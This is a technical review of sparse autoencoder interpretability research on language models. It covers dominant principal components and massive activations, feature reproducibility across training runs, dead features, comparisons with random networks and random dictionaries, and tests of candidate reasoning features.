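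When Delisle and Tan removed PC1 from GPT-2's activations, the median number of tiles fell from 65 to zero, just as the dense features disappeared in Gemma. But almost none of those tiles recur in another training run, so deleting a subspace cannot distinguish a meaningful feature from an arbitrary one that lies in the same subspace.

The choice of layer also limits the result. Sun and colleagues found that the dense subspace changes considerably between the early, middle and last layers, so an experiment on the last layer provides little evidence about the sentence and paragraph features in the early layers.

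### Testing the effect on output entropy

Changing a signal while the model runs can show what the signal does. Sun and colleagues did this for nullspace features, which lie largely in directions that have little direct effect on the predicted token but can still influence the model's confidence through normalization.

Write the final activation as $c+n$, where $c$ affects the predictions directly and $n$ is a perpendicular part that the output matrix $W_U$ almost ignores. After normalization, the scores for the possible next tokens are approximately

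$$\sqrt{d}\;\frac{W_U\,c}{\sqrt{\lVert c\rVert^2+\lVert n\rVert^2}} .$$

A longer $n$ shrinks all the scores without changing their order. If the top two tokens differ by 4 points when $n$ is zero, the first is about 55 times as likely as the second. If $n$ is as long as $c$, the gap shrinks to 2.8 points and the first is about 17 times as likely. The probability is then spread more widely, so the output has higher entropy.

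Sun and colleagues fixed the activation's component along one feature's direction at a constant value and measured the change in entropy on 10,000 tokens. Some nullspace features changed entropy much more than 50 randomly chosen features did, and feature 14325 had by far the largest effect. When they repeated the test with the normalization factor held at its original value, the effect was much smaller, as the formula predicts. So at least one direction that would look meaningless in a list of top examples has a specific function.

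The test is evidence about the direction rather than the specific dictionary entry, since any feature pointing the same way would give the same result. The result also doesn't extend to all nullspace features, because some had almost no effect on entropy. Sun and colleagues suggest that these may track other internal signals, such as attention sinks.

### Reproducibility across training runs

Retraining the dictionary makes it easier to judge whether a particular feature is arbitrary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared dictionaries that differed only in their random starting weights. When the dictionaries had about 131,000 features and were trained on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, they shared only 30% of their features.

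Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how reliably each feature recurs. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For feature $i$ of one dictionary, the recurrence rate over the other 95 is

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_j \cos\big(d_i, d_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big],$$

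where $d_j^{(k)}$ is feature $j$ of dictionary $k$, and the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. About 52% of features were stable, recurring in at least 95% of the other runs. About 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%. More training reduced the unstable share at first, but it leveled off near 8% at 10 billion tokens.

Gerasimov and colleagues removed random samples of stable and unstable features, taking four times as many unstable ones because they are active less often. Removing the stable features still did much more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Unstable features were also more likely to respond to a token's spelling. AI-generated descriptions mentioned a substring for 39% of them, compared with 11% of stable features.

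The individual unstable features differed between runs, but together they spanned similar subspaces. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in synthetic data with 32 dimensions, where 80 true features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in one plane. The trained dictionaries recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the features in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time because many different sets of directions can span a plane. This is the same ambiguity as in the example with $p$ and $q$. The simulation shows that shared subspaces can cause instability, but not that they cause all of it in real models.

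The sparsity rule also affects how many features are unstable. At about 60 active features per token, 0.3% of features were unstable with an L1 penalty and 10% with TopK. But the L1 dictionary left 16.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 10.8% for TopK.

### The features that rank highest

Delisle and Tan (November 2026) found an exception to the rule that important features recur. They trained TopK dictionaries with 64 active features on the middle layers of ten language models, using five million tokens of Wikipedia text in passages of up to 128 tokens. Most models had five training runs. For each feature, they measured its alignment with PC1 and its importance:

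$$a_j = \cos^2(d_j, v), \qquad I_j = \mathrm{CE}(\hat{x} - f_j d_j) - \mathrm{CE}(\hat{x}).$$

The alignment $a_j$ is the share of the feature's squared length that lies along the PC1 direction $v$. In GPT-2, random directions have an average alignment of 1/768, or about 0.0013. CE is the cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error, when the vector in brackets replaces the model's own activation. Importance is the extra error from setting one feature to zero.

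On average, 47 of GPT-2's 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 expected for 50 randomly chosen features. The pattern was similar in Qwen 2.5 7B and three of the four Pythia models. Alignment with PC1 explains this difference. Features with an alignment below 0.01 recurred at about the same rate as the whole dictionary. The rare features with an alignment of at least 0.6 recurred in every run, but five of the ten dictionaries had no such features. The tiles had alignments between these extremes, and at most 2.6% of them recurred.

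Each model had between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1% of its live features. Their share of the total importance was 2 to 66 times their share of the features. Live features are those active on at least about one token in a thousand, so these figures leave out the rarest features.

Tiles also take up most of the active features on certain tokens. On the 1.4% of GPT-2 tokens with unusually long vectors, about 63 of the 64 active features had an alignment of at least 0.01, compared with fewer than three on other tokens. In Qwen, even ordinary tokens had about 27 such features, which leaves much less room for content. This helps explain why the Qwen dictionaries miss a third of the variance outside PC1.

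Gerasimov and colleagues' results conflict with Delisle and Tan's less than they seem to. Gerasimov and colleagues sampled features at random from large groups, in which a few dozen tiles would have little influence. Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive correlation (0.11 to 0.19) between importance and recurrence across whole dictionaries. In the most affected models, only about the top 150 features recurred less often than average. Massive activations probably also had less weight in Gerasimov and colleagues' data. Their GPT-2 dictionaries left 10.8% of the variance unexplained, compared with 0.44% for Delisle and Tan's, a difference that is hard to explain if PC1 dominated both datasets.

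The ranking also depends on what replaces a removed feature. When Delisle and Tan replaced each positive activation with another positive value of the same feature instead of zero, the share of GPT-2's top 50 that recurred rose from 5.5% to 83%. This is probably because a tile's activation is nearly the same on every first token, so a typical value still cancels the other tiles' unwanted components. The same change raised the share in Pythia-1.4B only to 27.5%, so setting features to zero is not the only problem.

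### Training without PC1

Delisle and Tan's main remedy is to take PC1 out before training and put it back afterward. With $\mu$ as the average activation, the dictionary receives

$$x_\perp = (x-\mu) - \big((x-\mu)\cdot v\big)\,v .$$

The sum of the dictionary's output, the removed PC1 component and the average then replaces the activation in the language model. This step, called a bypass, leaves the model's attention sinks intact because the signal they depend on reaches later layers unchanged.

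They also tested a filter that needs no retraining. It keeps the original dictionary but leaves features with an alignment of at least 0.01 out of the ranking. The table shows the share of features that recur in another run:

| Model | Whole original dictionary | Original top 50 | Top 50 after filtering | Top 50 with bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.6% | 5.5% | 77.5% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 47.8% | 6.0% | 95.0% | 99.5% |
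| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9% | 6.0% | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.2% | 39.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 58.1% | 87.0% | 96.0% | 93.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.1% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 94.5% |

The filter is enough for someone who only needs a reliable ranking, and it excludes at most 4% of live features. The bypass also improves the dictionary, reducing the unexplained variance outside PC1 by 33.9% in Qwen and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models. Inserting the Qwen dictionary's reconstruction into the model did 44% less damage to its predictions. The bypass stores one extra number per token, but this explains little of the gain in Qwen, where 99% of the improvement in reconstruction remained after Delisle and Tan reduced the number of active features by one.

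Removing components beyond PC1 brought no clear further benefit. In Pythia-160M, recurrence among the top 50 rose from 4% to 86% when Delisle and Tan removed PC1, and stayed between 74% and 90% when they removed up to 50 components. This suggests that PC1 causes most of the problem.

They also checked whether the new top features were more useful. In one test, they tried to switch a model's preferred verb between "is" and "are" by copying the activations of five features from a sentence with a different subject. With features from the original top 50, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. With bypass features, it worked in 7.1%, 37.5% and 2.0% of cases, respectively. In Gemma 2 2B, it worked in about 64% of cases with either set of features.

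Features that recur more reliably are not always easier to describe. In one test, an AI model described the top features and a second model used the descriptions to predict where those features were active. The bypass raised the score for Pythia-1.4B from 0.55 to 0.73, where 0.5 is chance, but lowered the score for Llama 3.1 8B from 0.84 to 0.74. It changed the average accuracy of classifiers trained on 20 features by less than one percentage point.

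### Penalties, starting points and first tokens

Changing the training objective can also address the problem. When Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to TopK, recurrence among GPT-2's top 50 rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while the average number of active features fell only from 64.0 to 63.5.

For PC1 alone, the penalty should favor one fully aligned feature, but the number of partly aligned features rose from 65 to about 1,300, and 72% of them recurred. The penalty made the code for PC1 reproducible but did not confine it to one feature. The penalty's effect also depends on the training setup. In another GPT-2 experiment, with clipped gradients, the same penalty left an average of only 0.05 features active per token, and the dictionary explained almost nothing outside PC1.

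Starting one feature on PC1 removed nearly all the tiles and raised recurrence among the top 50 from 5.5% to 68%. It also worsened reconstruction and reduced the median number of live features from 2,864 to 2,106. Doubling the size of the dictionary instead left the median number of tiles at 64.

*Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) instead rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance, which gives PC1 no more influence on the loss than any other direction. Delisle and Tan tested a version of this on Qwen. It reduced the error outside PC1 by 39.4%, compared with 37.6% for the bypass in the same comparison. However, the overall error rose to 2.4 times its original value because the dictionary reconstructed PC1 less accurately.

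Dropping the first token is the simplest remedy, but it works only where massive activations are largely confined to that token. PC1's share of the variance shows where this is the case:

| Model | All tokens | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with a beginning-of-sequence marker | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, without the marker | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
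| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

In GPT-2, leaving the first token out of the importance calculation raised recurrence to 70% among the top 50, without retraining. In Qwen and Pythia, later tokens also have massive activations, so PC1 remains dominant. The two Llama rows show that the remedy can depend on how a researcher prepares the text as well as on the model.

### Where PC1 is not the problem

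Gemma 2 is largely unaffected. In the two models tested, PC1 accounts for at most 78% of the variance, and the most important features already recur more often than average. Some layers of other models can also be unaffected. In the final layer of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 accounts for only 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top 50 features recur without correction.

Many published dictionaries also avoid the worst of the effect. In the median Gemma Scope and Llama Scope dictionaries that Delisle and Tan tested, the error outside PC1 was at most 5% higher than the overall error. But for Gemma Scope 2, a newer collection for Gemma 3 models, it was 2.1 times the overall error.

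In DINOv2-base, the bypass reduced the unexplained variance outside PC1 by only one percentage point, and the share of all features that recurred fell from 29% to 17%. The success in language models therefore does not extend to every network with a dominant PC1.

Even in language models, the bypass barely improves overall reproducibility. Between 44% and 68% of live features recur across the models, with or without the bypass. Removing PC1 changes which features rank highest, but a third to a half of the dictionary still depends on the training run. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) tries to improve the whole dictionary by computing a separate sparse code for each activation, and reports more consistent features in several language and vision models.

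### Constant offsets and dead features

Massive activations occur on only a few tokens, but some networks also have channels with a large, nearly constant value on every token. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, show that these outlier channels can leave many of a dictionary's features dead, meaning they never activate on any input.

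With the biases starting at zero, the encoder's initial value for feature $i$ splits into two parts:

$$w_i\cdot x = w_i\cdot\mu + w_i\cdot(x-\mu),$$

where $w_i$ is the feature's encoder direction. The $\mu$ term is the same for every token. If it is large and negative, no input can raise the total above zero, so the feature gets no gradient and cannot learn. If it is large and positive, the feature is active on every token. Such a feature is dense at the start of training without tracking any property of the input.

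Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the offset as $\gamma = \lVert\mu\rVert/\lVert\sigma\rVert$, where $\sigma$ contains the standard deviation of each channel. If the varying part is normally distributed, the share of features whose value stays below zero on all of 100,000 tokens is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{4.26}{\gamma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The share is about 2% when $\gamma=2$ and 30% when $\gamma=8$, and it approaches 50% for very large offsets. TopK makes matters worse, because features with positive values also die if they never reach the top $k$. With 64 active features out of 8,192, up to 99.2% of the dictionary could be dead at the start.

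Across 454 combinations of model and layer, $\gamma$ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with feature deaths from negative values and 0.89 with feature deaths under TopK. GPT-2 dictionaries had almost no dead features, while 98% of features were dead at the start of training in dictionaries for AlphaFold3, a model of molecular structure. Subtracting the average activation reduced that share to under 5%. Training can also revive features, but this is slow when the offset is large because the decoder's bias must first move toward the average activation.

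Centering also improved the features that remained. In the protein model ESM3, a centered dictionary of 2,048 features captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentered dictionary four times as large captured 73.

Centering does not solve the PC1 problem, since Delisle and Tan had already subtracted the mean before training. It also fails when nearly all the variance lies in a few directions. In the genomic model Evo1, four of 4,096 principal components hold 99% of the variance. After centering, 73% of features were still dead at the start of training, but none were with whitening. Delisle and Tan's results for Qwen are consistent with this, as removing PC1 raised the number of live features from 5,098 to 7,638.

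### Whether removing PC1 removes content

The bypass restores PC1 before the language model continues, so the model loses nothing. But the dictionary no longer has a feature for PC1, so someone who uses it as a list of the model's concepts would miss any concept represented there. A concept only slightly aligned with PC1 would lose little. With an alignment of 0.09, for example, its direction would keep 91% of its squared length.

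Delisle and Tan trained classifiers to recognize sentiment, emotion and news topics from average activations, to test whether PC1 carries content. Deleting PC1 changed average accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points in all eight models. Classifiers that received only PC1 scored between 38% and 40%, compared with about 35% for guessing among equally common classes. This is good evidence that PC1 contains little about those subjects, though four classification tasks cover only a small part of what a text can be about.

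PC1 does contain other information. In Pythia-1.4B, its absolute value on tokens after the first has a rank correlation of about 0.55 with token frequency. In Llama 3.1 8B, PC1 alone explains 32% of the variance in how surprising the next token is. That may reflect position, because PC1 marks the start of a text, where the next word is hard to predict.

To see how much of PC1's effect comes from position, Delisle and Tan replaced its value in two ways. They used either its average over all tokens or its average at the same token position, and measured the model's prediction error:

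| Model | Unedited | Overall average | Average at the same position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.00 | 3.19 | 3.01 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.97 | 3.38 | 3.27 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 |

In GPT-2, Llama and Gemma, a token's position is enough to replace PC1 with almost no loss, so for predicting text, PC1 is close to a pure position signal. In Pythia-6.9B and Qwen, PC1 must also contain something that varies between texts at the same position, most likely which later tokens, such as full stops and newlines, have massive activations. This information depends on the input, but it is not a topic or a relation.

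The risk of losing content is probably greater where PC1 is less dominant, because the direction of greatest variance may not reflect massive activations there. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where there is little for the bypass to fix, it lowered recurrence among the top 50 features from 96% to 92%.

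## Comparisons with random networks and random dictionaries

Dictionaries for language models with random weights often get about the same automated explanation scores as dictionaries for trained models. Dictionaries with some parts fixed at random values can also score well on trained models. A high explanation score is therefore weak evidence that a feature represents a concept the model learned.

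### The logic of a null model

A null model is a copy of a system without the property that a researcher hopes to find. If the null model scores as highly on a test as the original system, the score is not evidence for that property. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The usual analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the number of regions tested.

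Correcting for chance would not be enough for many interpretability methods, whose results can be far better than chance but no better than those for a random network. Suppose a dictionary for a real network scores 0.85 on a test where guessing scores 0.5. If a dictionary for a random network scores 0.83, what the real network learned may account for only 0.02 of the score.

A random network shows what the architecture, the text and the SAE can produce when the model has learned nothing. Applying a random dictionary to a trained network instead shows how much of a score depends on what the dictionary learned.

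Bricken and colleagues made an early comparison with a random network by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer transformer. The dictionary trained on the shuffled network had many features for single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". It also had features that were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX or code, which the researchers could not interpret. When they inspected the features by hand, they could easily tell the random network from the trained one.

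### How automated explanation scores work

Large dictionaries have too many features to inspect by hand, so researchers often use language models to describe them. One model reads the texts on which a feature is most active and writes a description. A second model, or another copy of the first, then uses only that description to predict where the feature is active in other texts.

The prediction task has two common versions. In "detection", the model predicts which passages contain a token that activates the feature. In "fuzzing", certain tokens in the passages are marked, and the model predicts which markings are correct. A common score for both is the AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen correct example above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect predictions give 1.

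These scores measure how well a description predicts a feature's activity, not what kind of thing it describes. The description "the word 'papers'" is easier to apply than "arguments based on precedent", so a feature for a single token can outscore a feature for an abstract concept.

### Trained and random Pythia models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared five versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

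| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Randomized except embeddings | Trained | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights |
| Fully randomized | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights |
| Initial | As before training | As before training |
| Noise control | A new random vector each time a token occurs | Trained |

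The TopK dictionaries were trained on the residual stream, with 32 active features per token and 64 times as many features as the stream has channels. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model then described 100 randomly chosen features from each dictionary and predicted their activity.

In Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing results for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The random networks also resembled the trained one on standard measures of reconstruction. The trained and random networks differed more clearly in small models, where the random versions had relatively low explanation scores. Training some of the dictionaries on ten times as much text gave similar results.

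The explanation scores were not sensitive to the quality of the dictionary either. For Pythia-1B, Heap and colleagues also trained a limited dictionary, with only twice as many features as channels and four of them active per token. Its reconstructions were clearly worse, but its scores were similar.

Consistent token vectors seem to matter more for the score than learned computation. The fully randomized network scores well without any trained weights, and it always gives a token such as "papers" the same vector. The noise control has all the trained weights apart from the embeddings, but it gives "papers" a different vector each time the token occurs, and it doesn't score well. The comparison is imperfect because a trained network may behave abnormally when its input is noise.

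The difference is clearer in individual features. One feature from an untrained network was active on "trainers" in texts about tennis coaches, medical training equipment and running shoes. Another, from a fully randomized network, was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its top examples share only a string of letters, but the language model gave the feature a description that sounds semantic: nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something.

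### Token entropy

To measure how many different tokens a feature responds to, Heap and colleagues used a version of token entropy, the statistic that Mendoza-Smith combined with position entropy. The formula is the same as for position entropy, but it uses each vocabulary item's share of the feature's total activation in its top examples. Strong activations therefore count for more than weak ones. Four imaginary features show how it works:

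| Where the activation falls | Token entropy (bits) |
|---|---|
| All on "trainers" | 0 |
| Half on "trainers", half on "Trainers" | 1 |
| Half on "doctor", a quarter each on "nurse" and "surgeon" | 1.5 |
| Equally on the first tokens of 64 texts, all different | 6 |

In the trained Pythia models, average token entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random networks, it tended to be lower, and the features did not become more varied with depth. Token entropy therefore distinguished trained from random networks, unlike the average explanation score.

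Other work supports this interpretation. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) found that, as Pythia-410M trained, dictionary features for particular tokens were typically present from the first checkpoints, while features for concepts developed gradually. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* examined 3.5 million features from five trained models and found that single-token features were concentrated in layer 0, near the input.

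A feature can have high token entropy without being semantic. The first-token feature in the table has the highest entropy of the four, and features from the noise control had consistently high entropy because no token had a stable vector for them to respond to.

Heap and colleagues compared each feature's token entropy with its explanation score in Pythia-6.9B. In the random networks, features that responded to a wider range of tokens tended to have worse scores. Only the trained network had features that responded to many different tokens and were also easy to explain. This combination is better evidence of learned structure than either measure alone. It does not rule out positional features, since a feature for the first word of a sentence could respond to thousands of different tokens and also be easy to explain.

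### Why random networks have explainable features

A random network does not erase its input, because the token's embedding stays in the residual stream. Heap and colleagues also show that a random linear map preserves sparse structure. Suppose an input is a sparse combination of features plus some noise:

$$x = Dz + \varepsilon .$$

The columns of $D$ are the feature directions, and $z$ contains the activations, most of which are zero. Multiplying by a weight matrix $W$ gives

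$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon .$$

The directions have changed from $D$ to $WD$, but the same few features are active. If "papers" had its own direction in the input, it still has one in the output, and an SAE that finds it describes the random network correctly.

Real feed-forward blocks are not linear, so Heap and colleagues also passed artificial data through small random networks with one hidden layer. Before the data passed through a network, SAEs could represent data with sparse structure using much sparser codes than they needed for structureless noise. Afterward, the difference was much smaller. A random network may therefore create some apparent sparse structure as well as preserve existing structure. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect explains the results for Pythia.

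One reply to Heap and colleagues, based on the first effect, is that language contains real structure, and a dictionary that recovers it from a random network has not failed. Heap and colleagues largely agree. They claim only that an average explanation score cannot establish that a trained network's features reflect learned computation, not that those features are meaningless.

Random and trained networks also differ more clearly when the input itself has less meaningful structure. Heap and colleagues cite Karvonen and colleagues, whose SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. A word such as "serendipitous" is rare and already tied to a meaning, so even an untrained network can preserve that connection. A knight fork depends on the positions of several pieces, so no single token of a chess game contains it.

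### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and restricted the dictionary instead. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

- A frozen decoder has random feature directions that never change, while the encoder learns when each feature should be active.
- A frozen encoder has random encoder weights, while the feature directions and activation thresholds can still change.
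- A soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions, which training can change as long as each one keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

To compute the explanation score, GPT-4o-mini described 200 features from each dictionary, using up to 15 top examples per feature. For each feature, it then judged whether 100 passages activated it, 50 of which did, and the score was the share it judged correctly. Korznikov and colleagues report 0.87 for their restricted dictionaries and 0.90 for fully trained ones. The frozen encoder did worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7.

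They also tested probing and editing. Probing measures how well a classifier can recognize a property, such as the topic of a text, from one or a few features. Editing replaces some feature activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", for example, so that the model puts Paris in Japan but still answers that its people speak French. The table shows results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that limits the number of active features across a batch of tokens:

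| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No restricted dictionary matches the trained one on every measure, and the paper's main comparison uses a different restricted dictionary for each task. The frozen decoder comes closest on probing, with 0.69 against 0.72 for the trained dictionary, but does much worse on editing. The soft-frozen decoder matches the trained dictionary on editing, with 0.73 against 0.72, but is 0.06 behind on probing.

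Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the fully trained dictionaries were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. They explained significantly more variance in all 30. Some of the tests could hardly have shown a difference, because every dictionary in layer 19 of Gemma, including the fully trained ones, had an editing score between 0.49 and 0.51.

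Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured how much such scores vary when the same dictionary is evaluated with different random seeds. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a difference between two single evaluations was reliable only if it was at least 0.035 on one-feature probing, or 0.016 on explanation. By this rough guide, the probing gap of 0.03 could be noise, but the explanation gap of 0.03 probably isn't. Chanin also found that two other common scores could get worse as an SAE trained, which would make an untrained dictionary appear better than a trained one.

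### How random the restricted dictionaries are

The soft-frozen decoder can learn more than its name suggests. Let $r$ be a feature's random starting direction and $c$ the direction of a concept, perpendicular to $r$. Training can move the feature to

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,c .$$

A feature that starts orthogonal to a concept can move to the unit vector equal to 0.8 times its starting direction plus 0.6 times the concept's direction. Its cosine similarity to its start is then exactly 0.8, which the rule permits, and its similarity to the concept has risen from 0 to 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any feature starting with a similarity of at least 0.8 to a given concept is less than one in $10^{315}$. This practically rules out a close match, but a feature can still partially match the concept.

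Partial alignment is unlikely to be the whole explanation. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, a feature could reach a similarity of at most 0.31 to a perpendicular concept. Yet the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

Explanation and probing scores also depend on the encoder, which determines when a feature is active. Both versions with a restricted decoder have an encoder that can learn freely, so the encoder could learn to detect a concept even if the decoder represents it with a nearly random direction.

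A random encoder still receives activations from a trained network. If the network gives similar vectors to passages about deadlines, a random direction that happens to point slightly toward those vectors may be most active on those passages. With tens of thousands of random directions, some will point that way by chance. The concept would then come from the network, although the dictionary did not learn it. Good scores for random dictionaries therefore do not show that the network's representations lack meaning.

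Longer training may also increase the difference between trained and random dictionaries, because reconstruction can become good long before a dictionary settles on reproducible features. Korznikov and colleagues observed that a dictionary's directions had barely moved by the time its reconstruction was close to its final quality. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu studied dictionaries for a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, but the similarity between separately trained dictionaries kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and ended at 2.44 times the level for random dictionaries.

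### Synthetic data with known features

Nobody knows the true features of real networks, so Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial activations. Each was a vector of 100 numbers, the sum of about 20 of 3,200 known feature directions. They gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and average number of active features. They counted a known feature as recovered if some dictionary direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

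When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 despite explaining about two-thirds of the variance.

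These results show that a dictionary can reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of its directions are wrong. The exact percentages may not apply to language models, because the synthetic activations have only five dimensions per active feature, compared with about 14 in the main Gemma experiments, and their features occur independently. TopK's advantage on the synthetic data also did not appear on Gemma, where its restricted versions were again competitive. The preference for common features is consistent with the model by Michaud and colleagues, which also favors positional features.

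### Later comparisons

Studies from late 2026 found larger differences between trained and random dictionaries in other settings. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used features to match corresponding items, including terms in different languages and statements in formal mathematics. The trained dictionary matched items significantly better than a random one of the same size and sparsity in 16 of 17 comparisons. The random dictionary did worse than the network's original activations on every task.

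*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared a trained dictionary with a frozen decoder on numerical summaries of places on Earth. With 16 active features, the trained dictionary left 8.4% of the variance unexplained in one dataset, while the frozen decoder left 47%. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) studied a transformer trained on disease histories and found that simple rules predicted the activity of trained features better than that of random directions, with median scores of 0.70 and 0.22, where 1 is perfect. The network's own coordinates, used without a dictionary, scored higher still at 0.75 but reconstructed the activations poorly.

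Explanation scores can also be somewhat informative within a single dictionary. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found 4.5 times as many perfect scores among features that recurred across training runs as among those that did not. GPT-5 could also tell the two groups apart with 88% accuracy from the text of the descriptions alone.

### Judging a single feature

Dictionaries with very different features can have the same average score. For example, every feature in one dictionary might track a single token and score 0.9, while in another, half the features track tokens and score 0.95 and half track concepts and score 0.85. Both average 0.9, so comparing the averages would not show that only the second dictionary has concept features, or which features those are.

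A kind of feature found in a random network may still represent a concept in a trained one. For example, both networks may have a feature for "papers", which the trained model may use to predict the next word. A feature found only in the trained network may still be an artifact, such as one that tracks massive activations on the first token.

For positional features, the result of the comparison can depend on how a researcher randomizes the network. If a randomized GPT-2 keeps its trained position embeddings, a dictionary for the early layers could have features for the same ranges of positions as in the real model. If the position embeddings are random too, neighboring positions no longer have similar vectors, and those features should disappear. The Pythia experiments do not test this because Pythia uses rotary embeddings.

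A formal test for every feature would also need many random networks. *Dead Salmons* notes that with $B$ random networks, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 networks are enough to reach the usual 5% level for one test. But if a dictionary has 16,384 features and none is real, about 780 would pass by chance. Dividing the 5% level by the number of features would correct for this, but it would require more than 300,000 random networks unless the test pooled features from each network.

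Bricken and colleagues suggest looking at how a feature affects the model's later layers. SAE training doesn't use those layers, so if increasing a feature makes the model write text that fits the feature's description, that is evidence about the model and not just the dataset. A feature for the start of a sentence could also pass this test, because predicting the next word depends partly on where sentences begin.

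## Tests that change the wording or position of the input

Many features that seem to detect reasoning also respond to a few words that often accompany it. When Ma and colleagues inserted such words into ordinary text, 43% to 96% of the candidate features became more active, depending on the model, the dataset and the method of choosing candidates. None of the other candidates they examined met all their criteria for a reasoning feature. Edits that target position are less common, and most of the evidence from them consists of a few examples.

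### Why examples alone cannot settle a label

A label based on a feature's top examples describes a correlation. It summarizes the text around the feature's activations but does not show what changes in the model when the feature is active (*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, 2026).

A feature's activation can correlate very strongly with a label without showing that the label is correct. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studies sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. For each of 16 names, a dictionary of 1,024 features contained at least one whose average activation at the end of the sentence was 30 to 52 when that name was the indirect object and 0 to 7 when it was the subject. A natural label for such a feature would be "Mary is the indirect object", but it could equally represent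 the next word, because the model is about to write "Mary" in the same sentences.

More sentences of this type would not help, because both explanations make the same prediction for all of them. Separating the explanations requires sentences where "Mary" comes next but is not an indirect object. Position raises the same problem when every document in a sample opens with a title, because title words and early positions then always occur together. Editing the documents separates the two by putting title words late in the text and other words at the start.

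### Testing candidate reasoning features

Ma and colleagues' theorem shows that sparse coding can keep a fixed cue and lose the more variable parts of a behavior. They tested whether this happens in practice in six language models. They took 1,000 texts from the Pile, a large collection of general text, and 1,000 from one of two reasoning datasets, and cut them into passages of 64 tokens. One reasoning dataset had solutions to difficult mathematics problems, and the other had step-by-step answers to general questions.

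For each feature, they recorded the highest activation in each passage and compared the two sets using Cohen's $d$:

$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar a_{\text{ordinary}}}{s},$$

where $\bar a$ is the average of these highest activations and $s$ is their pooled standard deviation. The 100 features with the largest $d$ became the candidates. In the main experiments, their average $d$ was between 0.68 and 1.04, which is conventionally a medium to large difference.

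The candidates were still far from perfect detectors. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, Ma and colleagues also ranked features by how well they distinguished the two kinds of passage, measured by AUROC. The top 100 averaged only 0.67, where 0.5 is chance.

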